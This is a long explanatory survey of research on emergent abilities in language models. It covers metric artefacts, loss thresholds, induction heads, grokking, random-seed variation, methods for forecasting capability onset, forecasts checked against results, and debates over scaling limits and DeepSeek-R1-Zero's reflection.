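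These experiments prove that a metric can create a leap, but not that metrics created every leap in the 2022 list. The paper's limitations section states that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, was less careful in publicising the work, running an article headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Re-marking the arithmetic of existing models provides very weak support for that forecast.

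Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring might make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation, because many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a chain of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues' main contribution was to express the idea as a formula and test it.

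### The replies

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), replied that people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei is right about usefulness, but this does not affect the claim about forecasting, since a measure can be useless to customers and still give early warning.

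Wei also argued that some leaps remain when the metric changes. In one BIG-Bench task, models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. The loss on that task bends sharply at a certain scale, so all-or-nothing marking cannot be the cause. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it improves. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a task in which models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Scores fell with size across several earlier models, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

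Another of Wei's examples is less persuasive. Small models do worse when they write out their reasoning before answering, and large models do much better. This change is important, but it can happen without a sudden jump in accuracy. If accuracy with direct answers rises from 5 to 10 to 15 per cent as models grow, and accuracy with written steps rises from 2 to 9 to 20, then writing out the steps goes from hurting accuracy to helping it, even though both scores rise gradually.

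Wei's best reply was that he had seen no substantial evidence that researchers could use a smooth measure to predict exact-match scores in advance, though he thought it would be very valuable if they could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviour was unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Schaeffer and colleagues had made and confirmed several predictions about what different metrics would show for existing models, but none of these was about the score of a model that had not yet been trained.

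Barak explained why such a forecast is difficult. Many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, succeed only if every step in a series succeeds. The formula pⁿ then applies, but a forecaster has to know what the steps are to use it. The steps of a four-digit sum are fairly obvious, but people may not know how to divide up a hard proof or a large program until somebody has completed it.

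Even when the number of steps is known, a small error in the estimated chance of success at each step can greatly change the predicted success rate for the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a forecaster expects each to succeed with probability 0.99. The predicted success rate for the task is 37 per cent. If the true probability is 0.97, the rate is 5 per cent, and if it is 0.999, the rate is 90 per cent. Smooth progress can therefore produce a leap, as the metric argument holds, but the same formula implies that the date of the leap will often be hard to predict.

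### A threshold in the loss

A year later, Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported that some abilities stay at chance level even under smooth metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. The group trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave the models 12 tests, six in each language.

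Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. This helps to explain why thresholds based on parameter count had proved so unreliable. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on MMLU despite being less than a tenth of the size, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text.

On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one ninth, and then climbed gradually.

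Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with smooth metrics. The average probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. It did improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues might have expected, but that improvement did not require any knowledge of the answers. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5 on an exam whose correct answers are evenly spread. If it instead gives every option a probability of one quarter, its score falls to 0.75. The models did not get below 0.75 until they passed the same loss threshold.

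This weakens the earlier evidence from LaMDA, because some of the smooth improvement there might also have come from models becoming less confident. However, the curves in this study are flat and then bend upwards, rather than leaping suddenly. Forecasters who look only at the flat part will still fail to predict the rise, but they will have some time to react after it begins.

The threshold may help forecasters with abilities that have already appeared. If a laboratory knows that its models start to pass an exam at a loss of 2.2, it can use a scaling law to work out how large the next model must be to reach that loss. But the figure applies only to models that use the same training text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues also warned that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses. For an ability that no model has yet shown, nobody knows where the threshold is or whether one exists.

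### Is it all in-context learning?

Sheng Lu and colleagues challenged the 2022 list on different grounds in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). Researchers had usually tested models with worked examples in the prompt, or after fine-tuning them to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues suspected that these tests measured how well a model uses such help. They compared models with and without it in more than 1,000 experiments, and found little sign that abilities such as reasoning appeared with scale when models had no help. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

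If this is right, the fear that models have developed an unnoticed general ability to reason is less plausible, because their successes depend on their prompts. It also suggests a better way to forecast, which is to predict how in-context learning will improve instead of predicting 137 abilities separately.

But in-context learning is itself an ability that nobody designed, and GPT-3 was much better at it than smaller models, so attributing the other abilities to it does not explain them away. If it is behind most of the 137 cases, they are closer to one case with many uses. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that people now often use "emergent abilities" to mean in-context learning, which makes Lu and colleagues' conclusion sound more like a definition than a refutation.

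### Sudden or just new

The critics did change what counts as good evidence that an ability appeared suddenly. A jump in exact-match scores across a few widely spaced models is no longer enough. The jump should appear under a smooth metric, on a test with enough questions to detect rare successes, and with several model sizes around it. Few of the 137 cases meet that standard, though the phonetic alphabet and the two exams meet part of it.

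Both sides accepted that GPT-3 could add numbers that smaller models could not, so the dispute was not about whether larger models can do new things. Measured by edit distance, a model that gets half of its ten tokens wrong and one that gets nearly all of them right fall on the same smooth curve, but only the second is accurate enough to do accounts. Nobody had specified how GPT-3 should add, so its ability to do so is emergent in the broad sense, whatever the shape of its performance curve.

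The difference matters most for the harmful abilities that worried Ganguli and colleagues. Suppose that breaking into a computer system takes ten steps, and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.8. It completes the whole attack about 11 per cent of the time. A successor that succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 completes it about 90 per cent of the time. A laboratory that tests only complete attacks may regard the first model as unreliable and be surprised by the second. Testing each step separately might reveal the danger earlier, if the laboratory has identified the right steps.

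Some researchers think both sides should have looked inside the networks, not just at their scores. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a score is not enough to show emergence. They want evidence that the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour without reference to every parameter. Berti and colleagues use a similar standard and point out that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. By their account, researchers have found such evidence for a handful of abilities but have not yet looked for it in most of the 137 reported as emergent.

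## What changes inside a model when an ability appears, 2022–2026

Saying that in-context learning emerged in GPT-3 does not explain which parts of the network produce it or how those parts formed. Since 2022, researchers have answered both questions for a few simple abilities by examining the numbers inside a network and changing some of them to see what stops working. Forecasters could also use a part that forms before an ability appears as a warning.

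### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it copies from each earlier token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers can continue a repeated sequence. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the heads arrive at "sat" in three steps:

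1. A head in an early layer copies into each position a record of the token before it. The position of "sat" now holds the record "cat".
2. A head in a later layer compares the last token, "cat", with these records and gives most weight to the position whose record matches, which is that of "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" from that position and so raises its probability as the next token.

The later of the two attention heads is called the induction head. The procedure works for any tokens, including random strings that never appeared in training. It needs at least two layers in an ordinary transformer, because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

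Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra text helps. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise. Models with one layer developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

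The change made some predictions worse. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the design so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

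The evidence for large models is much weaker, because the group did not remove heads from its largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training. The layers of a large model may start to work together at this point, producing induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) that relatively little was known about how varied these heads are and how they form.

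Induction heads also can't fully explain why GPT-3 gained so much more from worked examples than smaller models did. After the jump, the difference in loss was about 0.4 at every size tested, and the smaller GPT-3 models presumably had induction heads too. The mechanism explains how a model can use its context at all, but not why a larger model uses it to unscramble words or add numbers.

### Grokking

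The first report of grokking concerned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it made hardly any progress for 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only after almost a million. The results at 10,000 steps would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

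Longer training does not always help. For one of the formulas that Power and colleagues tried, the network memorised up to 95 per cent of the table but did not learn to fill in the rest in the time allowed. The delay also depends on how researchers train the network. It grows quickly as the training data shrinks, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic.

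Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly what one network had learned. They had trained it to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were an hour on a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by

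cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w, the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, barely below the correct one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, using trigonometry that nobody had built into it. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

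Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, cutting the loss by 70 per cent.

They then looked back over the training using two measures based on the five frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when the output may use only those frequencies, and excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output may use anything else. A rise in excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the five frequencies even for sums it had memorised.

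| Passes through the training examples | Ordinary scores | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training examples soon correct, new ones wrong | The network memorises the examples and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | No visible change | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the network learns to add angles |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | New examples suddenly correct | The memorised answers fade |

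The score rose sharply only at the end of a gradual process, once the method was in place and the memorised answers stopped interfering with it. Nanda and colleagues attribute this final stage to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks every weight. Weight decay favours adding angles because that takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of sums. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. But weight decay can't be the full explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues didn't use it.

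This method has a serious gap as a way of forecasting. The researchers knew which five frequencies to measure only because they had examined the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the leap would come. Other mechanisms are also possible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers found different circuits when they changed the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) begins to fill the forecasting gap for the simplest cases by describing how such frequencies arise from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

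### Same size, different results

The 2022 list of emergent abilities came from comparing models of different sizes, usually with one training run per size. This method assumes that a second run at the same size would give much the same result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues checked that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

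At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers well and one that mostly could not. As models grew, the share in the successful group rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. For example, if there were ten runs at each size and every run scored either 0 or 100, the most common score would jump from 0 to 100 once more than five runs succeeded.

| Size | Successful runs out of ten | Average score | Most common score |
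|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 60 | 100 |
| 16 | 8 | 80 | 100 |

The average rises smoothly, although no model scored 20, 40, 60 or 80. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that it grows gradually with size. A laboratory that trained only one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump, but the size at which it saw the jump would depend partly on luck. At size 4, it would have a 60 per cent chance of concluding that models of that size can't do the task.

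Both sides of the dispute over sudden abilities were therefore partly right about the addition task. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the scoring method had not created the split. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, which shows there was also a real threshold. But most runs succeeded only in much larger models, so the size at which a single series of models suddenly improves is a poor estimate of the size an ability requires.

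Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for the MMLU exam the group reset the last attention layer and the output layer of an existing model, Qwen2.5, 80 times. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies with 500 million parameters split into some scoring near 0 and others scoring 25 per cent or more, while those with 1.5 billion all scored around 25 per cent or better. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the split mostly shows which copies had relearned to answer in the required form and is weak evidence of how well they knew the subjects.

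In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. On new sentences that distinguished the rules, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent. A few scored 0 because they had learned the word-order rule, which is wrong for English, and applied it consistently. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule reliably.

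### Learning where to look

If success depends partly on luck, something must happen only in the lucky runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Pythia, a public set of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

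One task was to finish a repeated string of numbers. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to do this, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. In the individual runs plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. These copies were usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps.

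Baherwani and colleagues then transplanted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version of the model just after the jump into the version just before it. The earlier version could now do most of what the later one could, with its other parameters unchanged. The heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, the same pair as in an induction circuit. They got similar results when models had to continue a numbered list or work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

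The transplants are stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing because they change what the model can do. However, the researchers chose the heads whose transplants helped most and tested each transplant on a single example. In further tests of the copying task, different examples became solvable at different times, and the heads that mattered for them only partly overlapped. The models were also small and the tasks simple.

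An artificial task suggests why the jumps are abrupt. Each model saw 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each of which was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. This is the parity problem that Tesauro and Janssens studied in 1988. Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help to solve it, so a model probably gains little by attending to only some of them. The models' loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell suddenly as they learned one output bit after another. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct bits, the models learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part was finding which bits to use rather than calculating with them.

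Models with more heads did better at this task, possibly because each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. If language models work the same way, greater scale makes an ability more likely to appear, and to appear earlier, but no size guarantees it.

### When "emergence" is the right word

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer and colleagues take their minimum requirement for emergence, a simpler description that still predicts a network's behaviour, from complexity science. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking any molecules. Five kinds of evidence can support a claim of emergence, though not all have to be present:

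- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organisation.
- Criticality: the organisation changes rapidly at some point, as when water freezes.
- Compression: the network makes use of a condensed representation of its data.
- Novel bases: it finds a small set of building blocks that can represent many cases.
- Generalisation: what it learned for one task works on others.

Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden jump in a score to a half-written program that does nothing until someone adds the last loop. Nobody would call the program's output emergent. They also set a stricter standard for emergence in systems that learn than in water or crystals. Training adjusts each of a network's parameters individually using a vast amount of human text, so an impressive output may show only how much the text contained.

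They judged the evidence for emergence in language models to be incomplete, but did not discuss grokking or induction heads. The table applies their minimum requirement to the cases above and to two they did consider.

| Case | Simpler description | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Adding angles at five frequencies | Yes |
| In-context learning in small attention-only models | Find what followed last time and copy it | Yes |
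| In-context learning in large models | The same, perhaps with looser matching | Not established |
| Copying in Pythia | Attention to the previous token, then copying | Partly, since many heads contribute |
| Adding 40-digit numbers | None identified | No |
| A network trained on lists of Othello moves | An internal picture of the board | Disputed, since it may be a collection of separate rules of thumb |
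| GPT-3's arithmetic | None identified | No |

Modular addition is the clearest case. The simpler description predicts the network's answers, and the network performs better when everything outside that description is removed. The researchers wanted a network that could add, but they specified only the answers. The network could have produced those by memorising, as it did at first, and it came to use circles without being instructed to.

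The requirement is useful for deciding whether someone has explained an ability, but much less useful for predicting one, because researchers have so far found these descriptions by studying networks that already had the ability.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to forecast the onset of an ability without knowing the mechanism behind it. If a model is too weak to do a task from a prompt, fine-tuning it on examples of the task may bring its score above chance. Fine-tuning therefore moves the onset to weaker models, and more examples move it further. Researchers can measure this shift in small models and extrapolate back to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

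The group treated a score as flat until the model's loss falls to some value E and as rising in a straight line after that. They fitted the formula

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. To forecast the onset for an ordinary prompt, they set D to the handful of examples that the prompt contains.

They fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the ability appeared at a loss within 0.1 of the forecast. They then left out the strongest of the small models to measure how early a forecast could succeed. The first model with the ability had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the models needed for a successful forecast on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on school maths problems, and about twice as much on the other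 two tests. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the MMLU forecast gives about a year's warning.

Under the 2020 scaling law for compute, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes almost three times as much compute, so a forecast that barely qualified, with an error of 0.1, could miss by as much compute as the advance warning it gave. Many of the errors were much smaller. The larger models also already existed, so the forecasts were tested on known results. The group's only forecast of an unknown result was that LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion, so the forecast could not be checked.

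Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the mechanism of induction heads to predict when an ability would appear during a training run. An induction head depends on an earlier head that records the previous token, so the earlier head should form first and give a warning. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, which they learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before that, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

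Howe derived a rule from these runs that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the warning. For example, a warning at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,825 to 6,125. Howe published the rule before training any of the models that would test it. All 10 forecasts were correct with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and 9 of 10 were correct with a different artificial language. The verdict for both tests is "right and on time".

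Howe next tried to make the rule fail by using a new language in which the next token depended on the previous one. This made a previous-token head useful even in models that could not develop induction. In 10 runs with such models, the rule gave 10 false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required the model's copying to have started to improve, gave none.

The fixed interval failed too. Halving either the learning rate (which sets how much each step changes the weights) or the number of examples per step more than doubled the delay after the warning. Howe replaced the interval with a proportional rule, in which the ability appears at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning. This rule gave 5 correct forecasts out of 5 in a third test, but it is much less precise. For a warning at step 5,500, the forecast covers a range of 1,375 steps, compared with a spread of 1,750 steps across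 the original 30 runs.

The method did not work for every kind of sudden learning, even in small networks. In Howe's experiments on grokking in arithmetic, no rule kept false alarms to 5 per cent, because runs that never generalised could show more signs of progress than runs that were about to generalise. For induction, Howe could choose the right signal because Olsson and colleagues had already analysed the circuit. Howe could also count false alarms by training models that were unable to develop it. A company training its largest model usually has only one run and no such models for comparison, and for most dangerous abilities nobody yet knows which part of the network would form first.

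## Forecasts of model abilities checked against results, 2021–2026

Howe could test a forecasting rule by training dozens of small models. Nobody can do that with the largest models, but forecasters have sometimes written down predictions about them before seeing the results. Steinhardt organised one of the first big exercises of this kind in August 2021, a few months before his essays on qualitative breaks.

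### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions of the best scores models would reach on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary school students, on which the best models at the time scored about 7 per cent. Another was MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The other two tested whether networks could recognise actions in short videos and images altered to cause errors.

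For June 2022, the median forecast for MATH was 12.7 per cent, and the best model scored 50.3. For MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1 per cent, and the best model scored 67.5. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions, so the verdict on both forecasts is "wrong". But progress on the altered images was slower than forecasters expected.

The contest website may have made the MMLU miss look worse. In a reply to Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that the site limited how wide a forecast could be. The forecaster saw a 40 per cent chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but was 90 per cent sure of missing the MATH result anyway.

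The forecasters expected a score of 52 per cent on MATH by June 2025, which seemed bold at the time and surprised Steinhardt. Google's Minerva model nearly reached that score in June 2022.

Minerva's results suggest that the forecasters missed gains from sources other than size. Google built Minerva from PaLM, whose largest version had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but solved only 8.8 per cent of the problems. A forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high if only size had changed. Google then trained PaLM further on mathematical text and had it write out its steps, which raised the score to 33.6 per cent. Sampling many answers to each problem and taking the most common one raised it to 50.3 per cent. This voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gets a problem right on a third of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more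 than a tenth of the time, the correct answer will usually win the vote.

In 2021, Steinhardt and the other creators of MATH estimated that, at the rate scores were rising with model size, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent. They concluded that progress would probably require better algorithms. They were right, but anyone who inferred that good scores were decades away was badly wrong, because better methods arrived in little more than a year.

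Steinhardt had also underestimated progress. According to his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, this persuaded him to register his own forecasts for the next round.

Other forecasters made the same mistake about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and specialists in AI gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had also forecast this event while arguing about whether AI would advance in leaps. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but giving about twice Christiano's probability to a single event is weak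 evidence that AI advances in leaps.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had an advantage over these outsiders because it could train small versions of the model it was forecasting. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The researchers fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

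L = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made the forecast soon after the training run began, without using any partial results from it, and GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve. The verdict on this forecast is "right and on time".

They also forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for a set of short coding problems. They extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, using the logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent is as large as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent, so progress by weak models is visible long before they are useful. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They published the curve for one group, for which the forecast was accurate.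 They reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This forecast was of a real ability, though a narrow one that smaller models already had to some degree. OpenAI published no advance predictions for the results that attracted the most attention, such as GPT-4's score on the American bar exam.

GPT-4 reversed a decline among earlier models on the test of judging bets regardless of their outcome. The test came from a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and other tasks from the contest showed similar reversals. When Wei and other Google researchers tried 11 of the winning tasks on still larger models, performance fell and then recovered on six and kept getting worse on only four.

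Schaeffer and colleagues investigated why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A forecast of loss concerns the probability of the correct answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers offered. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct option probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, and give the most tempting wrong option 0.10, 0.35 and 0.25. The probability of the correct option rises steadily, but the second model gets the question wrong while the other two get it right. Across five families of models and 12 benchmarks, each step from the probability of the correct answer to the final score weakened the relationship with compute. Forecasting the score would also require predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes with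 scale.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. They also show that even the loss curve is easy to miss in small models. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A laboratory that tries too few combinations may therefore wrongly conclude that a trend has broken.

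### Predictions that scaling would stop

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus pointed out that scaling laws are observations that might not last, and that loss does not measure understanding. He suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, citing signs that larger models were no longer improving much in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

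Google announced PaLM the next month, with large gains on many reasoning tasks, and Minerva followed in June. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and improved on all three abilities Marcus had named. The essay's forecast about reasoning and common sense was wrong. Its point about truthfulness has held up better, since later models still state falsehoods confidently, though less often.

Marcus did better with more specific predictions in December 2022, before he had seen GPT-4. He expected it to make foolish errors that users could not foresee, to invent facts fluently and to fall short of general intelligence. All of this was true of GPT-4 on its release. These predictions were easier to get right than a prediction that progress would hit a wall, because a model can improve a great deal and still have all three shortcomings.

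A second round of such predictions came in late 2024. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, as saying that the results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The next month he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers were getting faster but the amount of internet data to train on was limited.

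OpenAI's own figures now confirm the journalists' reports that its pretraining gains had slowed. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, had a somewhat lower loss than either.

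That does not mean pretraining had reached a limit. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the same figures as support for his view that pretraining never stopped working but became less exciting than other methods. GPT-4.5 partly supports him, because its lower loss shows that a better pretrained model was possible, although OpenAI chose to build its main products on cheaper models. Loss then fell quickly in 2026, so it was wrong to conclude from the 2024 reports that pretraining was finished. Sutskever gave no date for the end of pretraining, and he was right that researchers would turn to other methods.

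### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI had already shown one of those methods in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, but gave few details. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such a model. Its researchers started with a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, as was usual.

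In each round, the model wrote a batch of answers to the same problem. A simple program gave a reward for a correct final answer and for setting the reasoning apart from it. Training then compared each answer with the average of its batch:

advantage = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, without any information about which steps were good.

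During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. In one answer it stopped, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that nobody had programmed this reflection, which had emerged from reinforcement learning.

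### Did reflection emerge in R1-Zero?

Zichen Liu and colleagues, mostly at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, soon reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that DeepSeek's pretrained model already produced such moments before reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in answer length to a flaw in the training formula, which divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore received a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training favoured longer wrong answers.

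In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford compared two small pretrained models, Qwen and Llama, on a number puzzle. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did either. Qwen improved greatly with training, and Llama improved much less. Llama caught up when the researchers first showed it examples of checking and backtracking, even if the examples reached wrong answers. This suggests that the large gains from reinforcement learning depended on the model already having these habits.

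In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a set of MATH problems still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families.

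The dispute extends beyond style to ability. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models did better after reinforcement learning when allowed one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more when allowed hundreds. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256, so training that raises its success rate from 2 to 70 per cent may not have taught it anything new. On this view, reinforcement learning elicits abilities the model already acquired in pretraining.

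However, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks let a small model solve some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many tries it was given.

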